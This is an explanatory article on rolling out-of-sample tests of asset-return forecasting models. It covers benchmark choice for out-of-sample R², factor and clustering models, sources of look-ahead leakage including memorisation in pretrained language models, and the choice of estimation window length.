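# Rolling out-of-sample tests of asset-return models, and what goes wrong when asset clusters are re-estimated at each date

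## What a rolling out-of-sample test measures

A rolling out-of-sample test compares statistical models of asset returns by how well they forecast. The researcher estimates each model on a recent window of data, forecasts the next period, and records the error, then moves the window forward one period and repeats. After hundreds of rounds, the researcher can see which model's forecasts came closer to the actual returns. The test is called "out-of-sample" because each forecast comes from a model estimated without the return being forecast.

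Models are tested out of sample because returns are mostly noise. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, put the yearly US equity premium (the stock market's return minus the short-term interest rate) at 6.04% on average between 1927 and 2005, with a standard deviation of 19.17%. A regression with enough explanatory variables will always fit some of that noise. If k variables have no connection with returns, a regression on n observations still explains, on average, k/(n−1) of the variance. Fifteen useless variables and 120 months of data therefore give an average R² of about 12.6%. The coefficients reflect chance patterns in those 120 months, and a forecast built on them will usually do worse than a plain average of past returns.

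### Predictors that fitted the past

Welch and Goyal ran the test on variables proposed in finance journals as predictors of the equity premium, such as dividend and earnings ratios, interest rates, inflation and corporate share issues. For each variable, they re-estimated a regression every year on the data available up to then, beginning twenty years into the sample, and forecast the following year's premium. They compared these forecasts with a benchmark, the average premium up to the forecast date, using the out-of-sample R², which is one minus the model's summed squared error divided by the benchmark's. A negative value means that the benchmark did better.

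Most values were negative. Twelve of the models had no significant fit even in-sample. Of the five that did, only one, which used the share of equity in new corporate financing, had a significantly positive out-of-sample R² (2.04%). The worst model was the "kitchen sink" regression, which included all the variables. Its R² was 13.81% in-sample and −139.03% out-of-sample (both adjusted for the number of coefficients), and its typical error was almost six percentage points a year larger than that of the historical average. The arithmetic above explains most of this, because the earliest forecasts were based on twenty annual observations and more than a dozen variables. A ratio of consumption to wealth and income had an out-of-sample R² of 16.78% when data from after the forecast date leaked into its construction, and −4.33% when they did not.

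Some economists objected that an out-of-sample test discards data and so has less power than an ordinary regression to detect a real relationship. Welch and Goyal agreed that this is true if the relationship is stable and the model is correct, but those assumptions are what the test is meant to check. They added that if a lack of data were the only problem, forecasts would be bad early, when the estimation sample is short, and improve later, whereas the models they tested forecast better early and worse later.

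*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) examined 29 variables from 26 later papers, along with the original 17, on data up to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables had lost their significance even in-sample, and half of the remainder forecast poorly out-of-sample. A few still did reasonably well on both tests. Results vary widely in the table accompanying an earlier draft, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, which uses data to 2020. A monthly predictor from a 2013 paper by Kelly and Pruitt has an R² of 3.79% in-sample and −2.21% out-of-sample, while aggregate accounting accruals, in one of two annual versions, have 12.82% and 16.68%. Most of the accruals figure comes from the crash of 2000–2002, according to UCLA Anderson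 Review's *46 Possible Stock Market Strategies from Academics Get a Retest*. The article also reports that five of the 46 variables in the draft were still significant, and that none of the five significantly outperformed simply holding the market.

Timmermann (2008), in *Elusive Return Predictability*, argues that a real relationship can fade because, once enough investors adopt a forecasting method, their trading moves prices until the predicted return has already happened. Predictability would then come in short episodes. He found such episodes for one of his models in 1974–76 and 1983–87, but most of his models did no better than the average over the 36-year record. This is a good reason to keep re-estimating and re-scoring a model rather than judge it once on one long sample.

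### One step of the loop

Let W be the number of months in the estimation window and P the number of months in the evaluation period, over which the forecasts are scored. At the end of month t, the researcher estimates the model on the most recent W months and uses the latest values of its explanatory variables to forecast the return for month t+1. The forecast error is the realised return minus the forecast. The researcher then repeats these steps at the end of the next month.

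Suppose W = 5 and we regress each month's return on a signal x that is public by the end of the previous month. The five values of x are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the returns in the months that follow them are −1, 2, 0, 3 and 1%. Least squares gives a slope of 0.5, an intercept of −0.5 and an in-sample R² of 25%. At the end of month 5 the signal is 4, so the regression forecast for month 6 is −0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 1.5%. The historical-mean forecast is 1%, the average of the five returns. The return in month 6 is −1%, so the regression misses by 2.5 percentage points and the mean by 2. The squared errors are 6.25 and 4, and the loss difference (one method's error measure minus the other's, for the same asset and period) is 2.25, with the regression having the larger error.

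The window then moves forward one month, dropping month 1 and adding month 6, and the slope changes from 0.5 to −0.19. Replacing one of the five observations has reversed the sign of the signal's estimated effect. Since x is now 1, the forecast for month 7 is 1.69 − 0.19 = 1.5%, the same as in the previous round, and the historical mean is still 1%. The actual return in month 7 is 5%. The squared errors are 12.25 for the regression and 16 for the historical mean, so this time the loss difference is −3.75, in the regression's favour. Two rounds are too few to show which forecast is better. A real test continues for P rounds, and we then need a statistical test to judge whether the average loss difference is larger than chance would explain.

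### Rolling, expanding and fixed schemes

The example used a rolling window, which has a fixed length W, so each new observation replaces the oldest. An expanding window keeps all the data from a fixed start date. A fixed scheme estimates the model once, before the evaluation period begins, and uses the same coefficients throughout. In the example, the choice already affects the forecast for month 7, which was 1.5% with the rolling window. An expanding window would have held six months of data and given a slope of 0.31 and a forecast of zero. The fixed scheme would have kept the slope of 0.5 and also forecast zero.

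If the relationship between signal and return never changes, the expanding window is best, since more data means less estimation noise. If it drifts, old data mislead and a rolling window can win in spite of its smaller sample. Timmermann ran both on monthly US stock returns. His expanding window began in December 1959, his rolling window covered the latest 120 months, and both produced forecasts from January 1970 to December 2005. He reported the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, in annual terms. For a value-weighted portfolio of US stocks:

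| Forecasting method | Expanding window | Ten-year rolling window |
|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 15.87 | 15.93 |
| Autoregression on past returns | 15.92 | 16.01 |
| Two-layer neural network | 15.92 | 16.32 |
| Smoothing with a trend (Holt) | 16.41 | 18.36 |
| Average of the forecasts | 15.80 | 15.98 |

The choice of window has little effect on the historical mean, but it matters for the neural network, which has many coefficients to estimate and little data to estimate them from in ten years of monthly returns. Of the ten competitors Timmermann tried, only the average of the forecasts had a lower error than the historical mean under the expanding window, and none did under the rolling window.

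Fixed schemes are rarer in work on returns, but they are a useful baseline for measuring how much re-estimation improves forecasts. Roshka (2026), in *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure*, forecast a quarterly panel of 93 series, mostly the investment ratios of US firms, with some macroeconomic and institutional indicators. A model that forecasts each series from its own last value had an out-of-sample R² of 0.594 with fixed coefficients and 0.610 with quarterly re-estimation. These values are much higher than one should expect for returns, because investment ratios change slowly and last quarter's value is already a good forecast.

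### Errors, and what to divide them by

Squared error gives large misses extra weight, while absolute error counts each point of a miss the same, so the two can rank forecasts differently. In the worked example the regression missed by 2.5 and 3.5, the historical mean by 2 and 4, and a forecast of zero by 1 and 5. All three have a mean absolute error of 3, but their summed squared errors are 18.5, 20 and 26. The constant that minimises squared error is the mean of the returns, while the constant that minimises absolute error is their median, so the two measures favour different forecasts when returns are skewed. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) reports 487 one-step forecasts made with a rolling window of 400 observations. Its linear model had a larger squared error than the historical average whatever the number of predictors, but a smaller absolute error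 with only one or two predictors.

An RMSE of 15.87 says little by itself, because most of it is the volatility of the market. The out-of-sample R² removes that part by comparing with a benchmark b:

R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σ(r − b)²

where r is the realised return, r̂ the model's forecast, and the sums cover the evaluation period. Timmermann's averaged forecast under the expanding window, for instance, has an R² of 1 − (15.80/15.87)², about 0.9%, against the historical mean. His trend-smoothing method under the rolling window has one of about −33%.

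Everything now hangs on b, and papers differ in what they put there. Here are the two forecasts of the worked example again, with a summed squared error of 18.5:

| Benchmark b | Its summed squared error | R² of the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 26 | +28.8% |
| Historical mean at each date (1%) | 20 | +7.5% |
| Mean of the two test returns (2%) | 18 | −2.8% |

The forecasts are identical in all three rows. No forecaster could have used the last benchmark, because it requires the returns of months 6 and 7 before they happen. It is also the hardest constant to beat, because no other constant gives a smaller sum of squared errors. A paper that uses it sets a stricter test for its model, and its figure is not comparable with one measured against zero.

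Whether zero or the historical mean is the better forecast depends on how noisy the asset's returns are. Suppose returns are independent, with mean μ and variance σ². A forecast of zero has an expected squared error of σ² + μ². For the mean of the last W returns, it is σ² + σ²/W, where the second term is the error in estimating μ. The historical mean is therefore more accurate only when W exceeds σ²/μ². With Welch and Goyal's figures for the market since 1927, that takes about ten years. For a stock with the same average premium and twice the volatility, it would take about forty, which is longer than most stocks have been listed.

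This is why the usual benchmark forecast is zero for individual stocks and the historical mean for the market index. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) describes this convention and, for electricity, adds a benchmark based on the last observed price. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) also uses zero because historical means of single stocks are noisy. It computes an R² for each calendar year and averages over 23 years so that each year counts equally, whereas one R² pooled over all dates would give the volatile years most of the weight.

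The historical mean can be calculated in more than one way. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) compares its models with the average return over the same rolling window on which it estimates them. A model whose forecasts shrink towards a constant therefore ends up with an R² of zero. But with a short window the benchmark is noisy, and part of a model's advantage over it comes from that noise.

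The choice of benchmark matters less for monthly stock returns than in a two-month toy example, but its effect is still large enough to exceed a typical claimed improvement. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) forecasts 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016 and reports an R² of 0.049 against zero, which is 14%, or about 0.006, above its strongest fixed-window alternative. Suppose the portfolios had the average premium and the volatility that Welch and Goyal give for the market since 1927. The sum of squared monthly returns would then be about 0.8% smaller around their mean than around zero, and measuring against that mean would lower the R² by about 0.008, which is more than the 0.006 lead. Both methods' R² would fall, so their ranking would not change, but anyone who compares figures across papers could mistake a change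 of benchmark for a better model.

The choice of mean in the denominator changed the result more in Roshka's investment panel. His preferred model's improvement over a rival was 0.047 when the denominator used each series' mean within the test year, and 0.067 when it used the mean of the training data. A difference between two R² values is the reduction in squared error divided by the denominator, and the test mean gives the smallest denominator of any constant. Switching to a training mean that is constant through the year should therefore have shrunk the improvement, so the denominator can't be the whole explanation for the change, as Roshka suggests.

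### Forecasting a return and explaining it on the day

A second ambiguity is more serious, because it can raise R² from near zero to near 100% even though no one could have predicted returns any better. Many models of returns are factor models, which describe an asset's return as its loadings (regression coefficients) multiplied by the returns of a few common factors, such as the market or an industry. The researcher estimates the loadings on past data and then has to choose which factor returns to multiply them by.

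Suppose a stock has a loading of 1.2 on an industry index that gained an average of 0.03% a day over the estimation window. Today the index falls 2% and the stock falls 2.5%. Using the index's average past return, the model forecasts 1.2 × 0.03 = 0.036%, which is slightly further from the stock's actual return than a forecast of zero. Using today's index return, the model gives 1.2 × (−2) = −2.4%, which is close to the actual return. Measured against a forecast of zero, the R² for the day is −2.9% with the average past return and 99.8% with today's return. Both calculations use loadings estimated only from earlier data, and both are called out-of-sample.

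Some papers name this distinction. *RVRAE* (2024), which builds a factor model from a neural network, uses "total R²" for the R² computed with same-day factor returns and "predictive R²" for the one computed with the past average factor return. It reports that linear factor models can do well on total R² but much worse on predictive R². *Semiparametric Conditional Factor Models in Asset Pricing* (2021) estimates loadings for each month t from data through t−1, then recovers the factor returns by regressing month-t returns across stocks on those loadings. The factor returns are therefore known only after the month ends, but they are returns on portfolios whose weights were fixed beforehand, so an investor could have held them.

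The same-day error is useful for managing risk. If last year's loadings explain how assets move together today, an investor who knows them can hedge, or can estimate how much a portfolio might lose when an industry falls. A low same-day error is evidence that the factors describe risk well, but not that anyone could have known this morning that the index would fall.

The same-day measure can also be inflated. If the researcher recovers factor returns by regressing today's N returns on K loadings, even random loadings would explain roughly K/N of the variation. With ten random factors and 500 stocks, that is about 2%, more than most genuine forecasts achieve. *Conditional Moment Kernels* (2024), which evaluates its models on 594 months from 1972 to 2021, reports predictive and total R² side by side, along with an adjusted total R² that subtracts a penalty for the number of factors.

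*Enhancing a Risk Model by Adding Transient Statistical Factors* (2026) avoids the difficulty by splitting the assets. It infers the factor returns from the next day's returns on 90% of the assets and predicts the same day's returns on the other 10%, so no asset helps to determine the factor returns that explain it. Random factors added as a control brought no improvement, as should be the case. The result, headed "Out-of-Sample R²", measures how well some of the next day's returns can be estimated from the rest, though a reader could mistake it for a measure of how well they can be forecast a day ahead.

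### Sorting assets into clusters

A researcher can define factors by grouping assets according to their past returns, instead of using industries from a published list. In this approach, called clustering, an algorithm assigns each of N assets to one of K groups, so that assets within a group resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. The resulting assignment is called a partition. *A review of two decades of correlations, hierarchies, networks and clustering in financial markets* (Marti, Nielsen and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea back to a 1966 paper by Benjamin King on US stocks, and the now standard method to the physicist Rosario Mantegna in 1999.

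The procedure first converts the correlation ρ between each pair of return series to a distance, d = √(2(1 − ρ)). Perfectly correlated assets are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at 1.41, and perfectly negatively correlated ones at 2. If we rescale each return series to have mean zero and length one, d is the straight-line distance between the two series, treated as points in a space with one dimension per date.

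In that space k-means is the simplest algorithm. The user chooses K, and the algorithm starts with K centres, often picked at random. It assigns every asset to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assets, and repeats these two steps until no asset changes group. Each round lowers the summed squared distance between assets and their centres, but the final grouping depends on the starting centres, so users usually run the algorithm from many starts and keep the grouping with the lowest total.

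Hierarchical clustering works from the bottom up. Every asset begins as its own cluster, the algorithm merges the two closest clusters, and it goes on merging until one is left. Cutting the resulting tree at some height gives a partition. What "closest" means for clusters of several assets is the linkage rule:

- Single linkage takes the smallest distance between a member of one cluster and a member of the other.
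- Average linkage takes the mean of all such distances.
- Ward's method merges whichever pair adds least to the summed squared distance of assets from their cluster centres, the same quantity that k-means tries to minimise.

An example with four stocks shows that the choice of linkage rule can change the clusters. Suppose the correlations are 0.7 between A and B, 0.65 between B and C, 0.6 between C and D, 0.3 between A and C, and 0.2 between D and each of A and B. All the rules first join A and B, at a distance of 0.77. Single linkage then adds C to that pair, because C is only 0.84 from B, and the two-cluster partition is {A, B, C} and {D}. Average linkage uses C's average distance to A and B, which is 1.01, so it joins C to D at 0.89 instead and produces {A, B} and {C, D}. Ward's method gives the same partition as average linkage here, since joining C and D adds 0.4 to the sum of squares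 and joining C to the first pair would add 0.6. Single linkage is prone to chaining, in which a string of neighbours ends up in one cluster although its two ends have little in common. Marti and colleagues list chaining among the possible reasons why small changes in the data can greatly alter the clusters from the standard recipe.

People who model returns use clusters for two main purposes. The first is pooled estimation. A regression on a single stock is noisy, so they estimate a common slope for all the stocks in a cluster. Pooling reduces the variance of the estimate, but by less than the number of stocks suggests, because the stocks' errors are correlated. If 20 stocks respond to the same signal with the same slope, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the pooled slope is about a third of the variance of a single stock's slope. With uncorrelated errors, it would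 be a twentieth.

Pooling unlike assets can also make forecasts worse. When Roshka added one set of common factors to the forecasts of all 93 series, the average R² rose, but the R² for firms in the diversified sector was 2.3 percentage points lower than without the factors. Using a separate factor model for each block of series raised the R² of the whole panel from 0.630 to 0.677. He took the blocks from economic labels, whereas a clustering algorithm would try to find such blocks from past returns alone.

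The other purpose of clustering is to make risk factors. The average return of the assets in a cluster, the cluster index, replaces an industry index, and each asset has a loading on it. Pooled regressions on lagged signals produce forecasts, but multiplying a loading by the cluster's return on the same day only explains the asset's return. Comparing clusterings in this second way is a comparison of risk models, whatever the paper calls its error. For either purpose, the researcher may recompute the clusters as the window moves, since companies and markets change. Marti and colleagues call it an interesting but difficult question whether the changes that then appear in the correlation structure are signal or statistical noise.

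## Keeping later information out

Moving the window forward keeps the return being forecast out of the regression, but information that was not available on the forecast date can still enter at any of the test's many other steps. Researchers call this look-ahead. It can reverse a result, as it did for the ratio of consumption to wealth and income in Welch and Goyal's tests.

### The list of assets

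The crudest way to leak later information into a test is to include only assets that survived to the end of the data. A researcher who tests a model on the returns since 2005 of today's members of a stock index leaves out every company that failed or shrank out of the index, and nobody in 2005 could have known which companies those would be. Audrino and Chassot (2024), in *HARd to Beat*, compared forecasts of the daily volatility of US stocks. Of 6,061 stocks, they kept the 1,445 that were present from January 2015 to October 2023, so a company that left the market in 2022 is missing from their forecasts for 2016. They found that a simple linear model, re-estimated every day, was as good as machine learning. Every method was tested on the same stocks, so the comparison is fair for survivors, but the ranking could differ for companies heading for bankruptcy.

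Survivorship can also let later information into data that seem free of it. Roshka ranks 82 firms by their investment ratios each quarter, using only that quarter's ratios. But he selected the 82 because they had complete data from 2005 to 2025, so a firm's rank in 2008 depends on which other firms would survive to 2025. He suspects that this selection makes his panel too uniform and understates his result, but he has not tested this.

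Some filters require data from after the forecast date. In *Exploiting Common Volatility Dynamics in High-Dimensional Portfolio Selection*, Ammon and Heinz (2026) select stocks each month from the companies then in the S&P 500 index of large US companies, which avoids using a list limited to survivors. They then require each stock to have returns for the full ten-year estimation window and for the next 21 trading days, on which they test their portfolios. The second condition removes stocks that are about to stop trading, which an investor could not know in advance.

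The filter for complete histories excludes 11.20% of stocks on average. This figure combines past and future gaps, but most of the excluded stocks probably belong to companies with less than ten years of returns. If 3% of index members stopped trading each year, only about 0.25% would do so in a given month. The effect on the comparison between methods is therefore probably small, but the returns themselves may be too high. If one of 500 equally weighted stocks loses all its value and the filter removes it, the portfolio's return for that month is 0.2 percentage points too high.

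To keep later information out, a test should start from a list of assets with entry and exit dates and select assets using only data up to date t. A stock that stops trading during the test month stays in the test until its last price, and its return includes whatever its holders received at the end. These corrections can matter a great deal. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) reports that tests with the FINSABER framework found that much of the excess return of trading strategies based on language models vanishes after controls for survivorship and look-ahead.

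### Release dates and revisions

Company accounts for the quarter to March reach the public in April or May, but many data files list them under 31 March. Roshka puts the delay for US firms at 30 to 45 days. When he lagged all the firm data by one quarter to check his results, the gain in R² from his block models fell from 0.047 to 0.038.

This lag shifts both the data he forecasts from and the quantities he forecasts. At the end of June, the lagged model uses the ratio for January to March to predict the still unpublished ratio for April to June. That forecast is legitimate, but it is for a quarter that has just ended. To predict the ratio for July to September, the model would have to forecast two quarters beyond the last published figure. The correlation between successive quarters in his firm data is about 0.60, so the correlation over two quarters would be about 0.36 if the ratios follow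 a first-order autoregression.

Official statistics are also revised after their first release, and a file downloaded today holds the latest version. A real-time test needs the versions available on each forecast date, which economists call vintages. Share prices adjusted for later splits cause a similar problem. A stock that traded at $400 in 2020 and later split ten for one appears in adjusted data at $40. The adjustment doesn't affect its returns, but a rule that buys stocks with low prices would now pick companies whose shares later rose so much that they split.

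With daily data, the time of day also matters. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses news headlines from 4 p.m. on day t−1 to 4 p.m. on day t to predict the return from the close on day t to the close on day t+1. This alignment is correct, although an investor would have had no time to act on a headline from 3:59 p.m.

The remedy for all of these problems is to store with every number both the period it describes and the time it became public, and to select data by the time it became public.

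### Cleaning and scaling

Min-max scaling maps a series to the range from 0 to 1 by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range. Suppose a volatility index stands at 20 and has so far moved between 10 and 40, which gives a scaled value of 0.33. If the index reaches 80 two years later and the researcher takes the minimum and maximum from the full sample, the scaled value for the earlier date is 0.14, which reflects a crisis that had not happened yet.

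The leak does no harm in an ordinary regression on that series alone, because the bounds rescale every observation in the same way and the coefficients adjust. It matters when a method compares series with one another or penalises large coefficients, as pooled regression, ridge regression and clustering do. Roshka scaled seven macroeconomic series with full-sample bounds before pooling them with the rest. When he recomputed the bounds each quarter from data up to that quarter, his gain barely changed, from 0.047 to 0.048.

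Full-sample means are more dangerous for returns. If a researcher subtracts each stock's full-sample average from its returns, forecasting zero for the adjusted return is the same as forecasting that average for the original return, and no one could have known the average at the time. As with the bounds, the solution is to compute means, standard deviations and outlier cut-offs at each step, using only data up to t.

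Rules for removing bad data can also let in later information. Ammon and Heinz delete a daily return above 100% if the next day's return is below −50%, and the reverse, and fill the gap by interpolating between the neighbouring days. For the last day of an estimation window, both the decision to delete and the replacement value depend on the first day of the test month. Such pairs of returns are rare among large stocks, but might not be among small stocks with erratic prices.

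### Targets that end after the forecast date

Researchers often use monthly data to forecast the return over the next 12 months. Each row of the training data pairs the signal at the end of month s with its target, the return over months s+1 to s+12. At the end of month t, the latest row with a known target is row t−12. The eleven rows from t−11 to t−1 have targets that end in months t+1 to t+11. If the researcher built the table in advance from the whole price history, these targets are already filled in, and a window defined as "the last 60 rows" includes them.

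The resulting overstatement of accuracy is large. The target of row t−1 shares 11 of its 12 months with the target the model has to forecast, that of row t. Suppose monthly returns are independent with variance σ², so that nothing can predict them. If a model copies the target of row t−1, its error is the difference between the returns of months t and t+12, and its expected squared error is 2σ². A forecaster who knows the true mean has an expected squared error of 12σ². Relative to this forecaster, the copying model has an out-of-sample R² of 83%. The historical mean benefits too, since averaging all 60 rows gives an R² of about 18% relative to averaging only the 49 legitimate ones.

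Purging means deleting the training rows whose targets overlap the period being tested. In a rolling test whose target spans h periods, the last usable row for a forecast made at date t is t−h.

Purging takes more care when the researcher uses cross-validation inside the estimation window, for example to tune a model. Cross-validation holds out one block of rows at a time and fits the model on the rest, including later rows. Suppose the window has 120 rows and the held-out block is rows 49 to 60. Their targets run from month 50 to month 72, so purging removes rows 38 to 48 and rows 61 to 71. Row 72's target does not overlap the held-out targets, but if its signal is the return over the past 12 months, that signal covers months 61 to 72, which are part of those targets. An embargo breaks this link by also removing rows just after the purged ones, here rows 72 to 83. Together, the two steps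 remove 34 of the 108 training rows. The financial researcher Marcos López de Prado developed this form of cross-validation in 2017. In the outer loop of a rolling test, no training rows come after the test period, so no embargo is needed.

### Settings and clusters chosen with hindsight

A researcher who tries ten values of K, the number of clusters, and reports the one with the lowest test error has used the test period to choose the model. If all ten forecast equally well and their errors were independent, the best would still look about 1.5 standard errors better than the average.

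Roshka used the ten test years, 2015 to 2024, to decide which groups of series should have their own factor model. He tried ten candidate groups and selected three. One merged technology with healthcare firms and raised R² by 0.031, although the two groups had separately added only 0.014 and 0.001. He then fixed the grouping using only data from 2005 to 2014 and found a gain of 0.050 over the same test years. This is reassuring, although he still calls the original grouping exploratory.

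The cleaner solution is to choose the number of clusters, K, inside each window. With 120 months, the researcher can cluster and fit on the first 96 for every candidate K, score each candidate on the next 24, take the best K, re-estimate on all 120 months and forecast month 121. The test errors then include any error from choosing K badly. Similarly, He and colleagues pick one of three ways of turning a headline into numbers at each date, based on its performance up to that date. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) averages the portfolios from all eleven settings of a penalty instead of choosing one.

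Clusters can leak later information even when K is fixed. Some researchers cluster the assets once, on the full sample, and then run a rolling regression with those groups. If 100 stocks have unrelated returns over 60 days, the sample correlation between any two has a standard error of about 0.13, so most stocks will have a correlation of about 0.3 with at least one other by chance. If a researcher pairs stocks on those 60 days and measures the fit on the same days, a stock's partner will explain about a tenth of its variance, whereas a partner chosen on the previous 60 days would explain none. With 2,500 days, the share explained by chance shrinks to about 0.25%.

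In real data, changes in companies' businesses create a further leak. Full-sample clusters can place a company in 2012 with peers it gained only by changing its business in 2019. Industry labels have the same problem if the list gives only each company's latest label. The researcher should either freeze a partition estimated before the evaluation period or estimate a new one at each date using only data up to that date.

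### Pretrained models

A language model's training text usually covers the dates on which a researcher wants to test it. Moving the window does not keep later information out, because the researcher re-estimates only the regression built on top of the language model and uses the same language model at every date. The same applies to time-series models pretrained on past prices.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training text ends in October 2023, whether US GDP growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% for those from then to October 2023, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after October 2023 it was right 40% of the time, although this figure can rest on only a handful of quarters. Removing companies,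 places, dates and numbers from earnings-call transcripts did not solve the problem either, as GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

Some researchers argue that a language model's accuracy on dates inside its training period cannot measure forecasting skill, because a correct answer could come from either skill or memory. Low accuracy does not prove that the model is forecasting without later information, since it may be imitating a forecaster who lacks that information. Later information can also affect judgements about old text. For example, a model might rate a 2007 article on housing as negative because its training text covers the 2008 crash.

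Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, test whether a language model recalls past share-price moves from its training text. They give Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model whose training text ends in December 2023, only a company's name, its ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model can also answer "unknown". They measure recall as the total probability the model puts on "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares jumped after news of a government loan, the model put a probability of 0.9999 on "up" without seeing any headline. Average recall falls to about zero for dates after December 2023.

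They then tested whether the model's reading of headlines predicts returns better where recall is high. A one-step increase in the model's signal was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day, and a one-standard-deviation increase in recall added 0.067 percentage points to that effect. In 2024 data, the added effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Memory therefore seems to account for a noticeable part of the model's apparent skill.

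Others think the problem is small in practice. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and DeepSeek*, used GPT-3.5, whose training text ends in September 2021, to classify front-page news in the *Wall Street Journal* and forecast the US stock market. The out-of-sample R² was 1.17% for 2006 to 2022. They argue that a model trained only on text up to 2006 would have done about as well. Their reasons are that the meaning of words changes slowly, that GPT-4 did slightly worse despite its later training text, that GPT-3.5's lead over an older language model did not jump in the years covered only by GPT-3.5's training text, and that performance did not drop after September 2021. Only the last comparison includes forecasts free of the leak, and those cover just fifteen months. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that such short samples cannot separate real skill from undetected memory.

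A more direct approach is to train a separate model for each date. He and colleagues built small language models for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text published by then, and used the previous year's model to read each year's news. A portfolio that bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility) of 4.80 between 2008 and July 2023. The same strategy using Llama 3.1, which is more than fifty times as large and whose training text covers the whole period, had a ratio of 4.90, and the difference was not significant. They conclude that look-ahead bias is modest in this task.

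Kelly and colleagues did the same on a larger scale, using a model with 4 billion parameters, a trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text and a new version every December from 2013 to 2024. Their portfolios had Sharpe ratios of roughly 1.0 to 1.5 between 2014 and May 2020, close to the ratios they got by using the final version for every year. But the standard error of a Sharpe ratio over six and a half years is about 0.4, so the test could miss a moderate bias in either direction.

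These findings do not necessarily conflict. Gao and colleagues ask the model directly for an answer, while the yearly models supply only embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. A separate step then fits weights to those numbers on past returns, so the model's memory of a single event can affect the prediction less. Embeddings can still carry some of what the model remembers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-based embeddings of a sentence naming only a quarter and an indicator help predict the indicator's value.

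Language models with a fixed training cutoff need checking too, because web pages can carry the wrong publication date, as *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) points out. The paper tests its yearly models by asking who won the US presidential elections after each model's cutoff, and they named none of the five winners correctly. *DatedGPT* (2026) measures perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text, and finds a clear reversal at each model's cutoff date.

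Without such a model, the researcher can score only the dates after the cutoff. For Llama-3.3-70B, that left 35 complete months by the end of November 2026. In a single series of that length, a signal with a true monthly R² of 1% would have an expected t-statistic of only about 0.6, below the usual threshold of 2. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes live tests as scoring only events still unresolved when the model answers. Such tests remove the leak completely, but evidence accumulates just as slowly.

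### Deleting the future and running again

A researcher can check for many of these leaks at once by deleting everything after a forecast date t from a copy of the raw data, rerunning the whole pipeline from the beginning, and comparing the new forecast with the original. The two should be identical. Algorithms with random starts, such as k-means, need a fixed seed, and running the unaltered pipeline twice beforehand shows whether its results are reproducible.

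If the code cannot handle a shorter file, later values can be replaced with random numbers instead, but this test is weaker in two ways. If the replacements fill the same cells as the original data, a filter that requires 21 future returns will still pass the same stocks. And if the later values are only shuffled, the full-sample minimum, maximum and mean stay the same, so the test will miss a scaling leak. The random numbers should therefore have a very different scale from the original data.

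| Leak | Does deleting later data reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Filter that requires returns after t | Yes |
| List of survivors compiled later | No, the list is the same in both runs |
| Publication lag | Only if the deletion goes by release date |
| Revised figures | No, unless the data include vintages |
| Full-sample scaling or cleaning | Yes, if the run starts from unscaled data |
| Overlapping targets | Yes, if the run rebuilds the targets from returns |
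| K chosen on the test period | Only if the run repeats the choice |
| Full-sample clusters | Yes, unless the run loads them from a file |
| Pretrained model with later text | No |

Checking a single date is not enough, because some leaks affect forecasts only on some dates. The cleaning rule of Ammon and Heinz changes a forecast only when an extreme return falls on the last day of a window, so the researcher should either check every date or plant such a return in the data. It also helps to add next month's return as a signal on purpose and confirm that the check fails.

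The check misses leaks from files that look the same on every date. For these files, the researcher has to find out when the asset list was compiled, which version of each statistic the file contains, and when the training text of any pretrained model ends.

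## Choosing the window length and the refit interval

A longer estimation window makes the estimates less noisy but includes more outdated data. The best length depends on how noisy returns are and on how fast the average return, or its relationship with the signals, changes.

### An average that drifts

A simple forecast of next month's return is the average of the last W monthly returns. Suppose each return is a true mean plus noise with standard deviation σ, and the true mean takes a random step every month with standard deviation q. Next month's noise is unpredictable, so the choice of W depends on how far the average is likely to be from next month's true mean.

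Averaging W returns leaves noise with a variance of σ²/W. Drift adds to this because the returns in the window reflect earlier values of the mean. The latest step in the mean came after every return in the window, so the average misses it entirely. The step before came after all but one of the returns, so the average misses (W−1)/W of it, and so on back to the oldest step, of which it misses 1/W. Squaring these fractions and adding them up gives a variance of about q²W/3. The added error, on top of next month's noise, is therefore about

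σ²/W + q²W/3

Doubling W halves the noise term and doubles the drift term. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal, at W = √3·σ/q, which is about 78 months when σ = 4.5% and q = 0.1% a month. The errors below are in squared percentage points, and the variance of returns is about 20 in the same units.

| Window (months) | Noise term | Drift term | Added error | Share of return variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
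| 12 | 1.69 | 0.04 | 1.73 | 8.5% |
| 39 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 3.2% |
| 78 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 2.6% |
| 156 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 3.2% |
| 240 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 4.4% |

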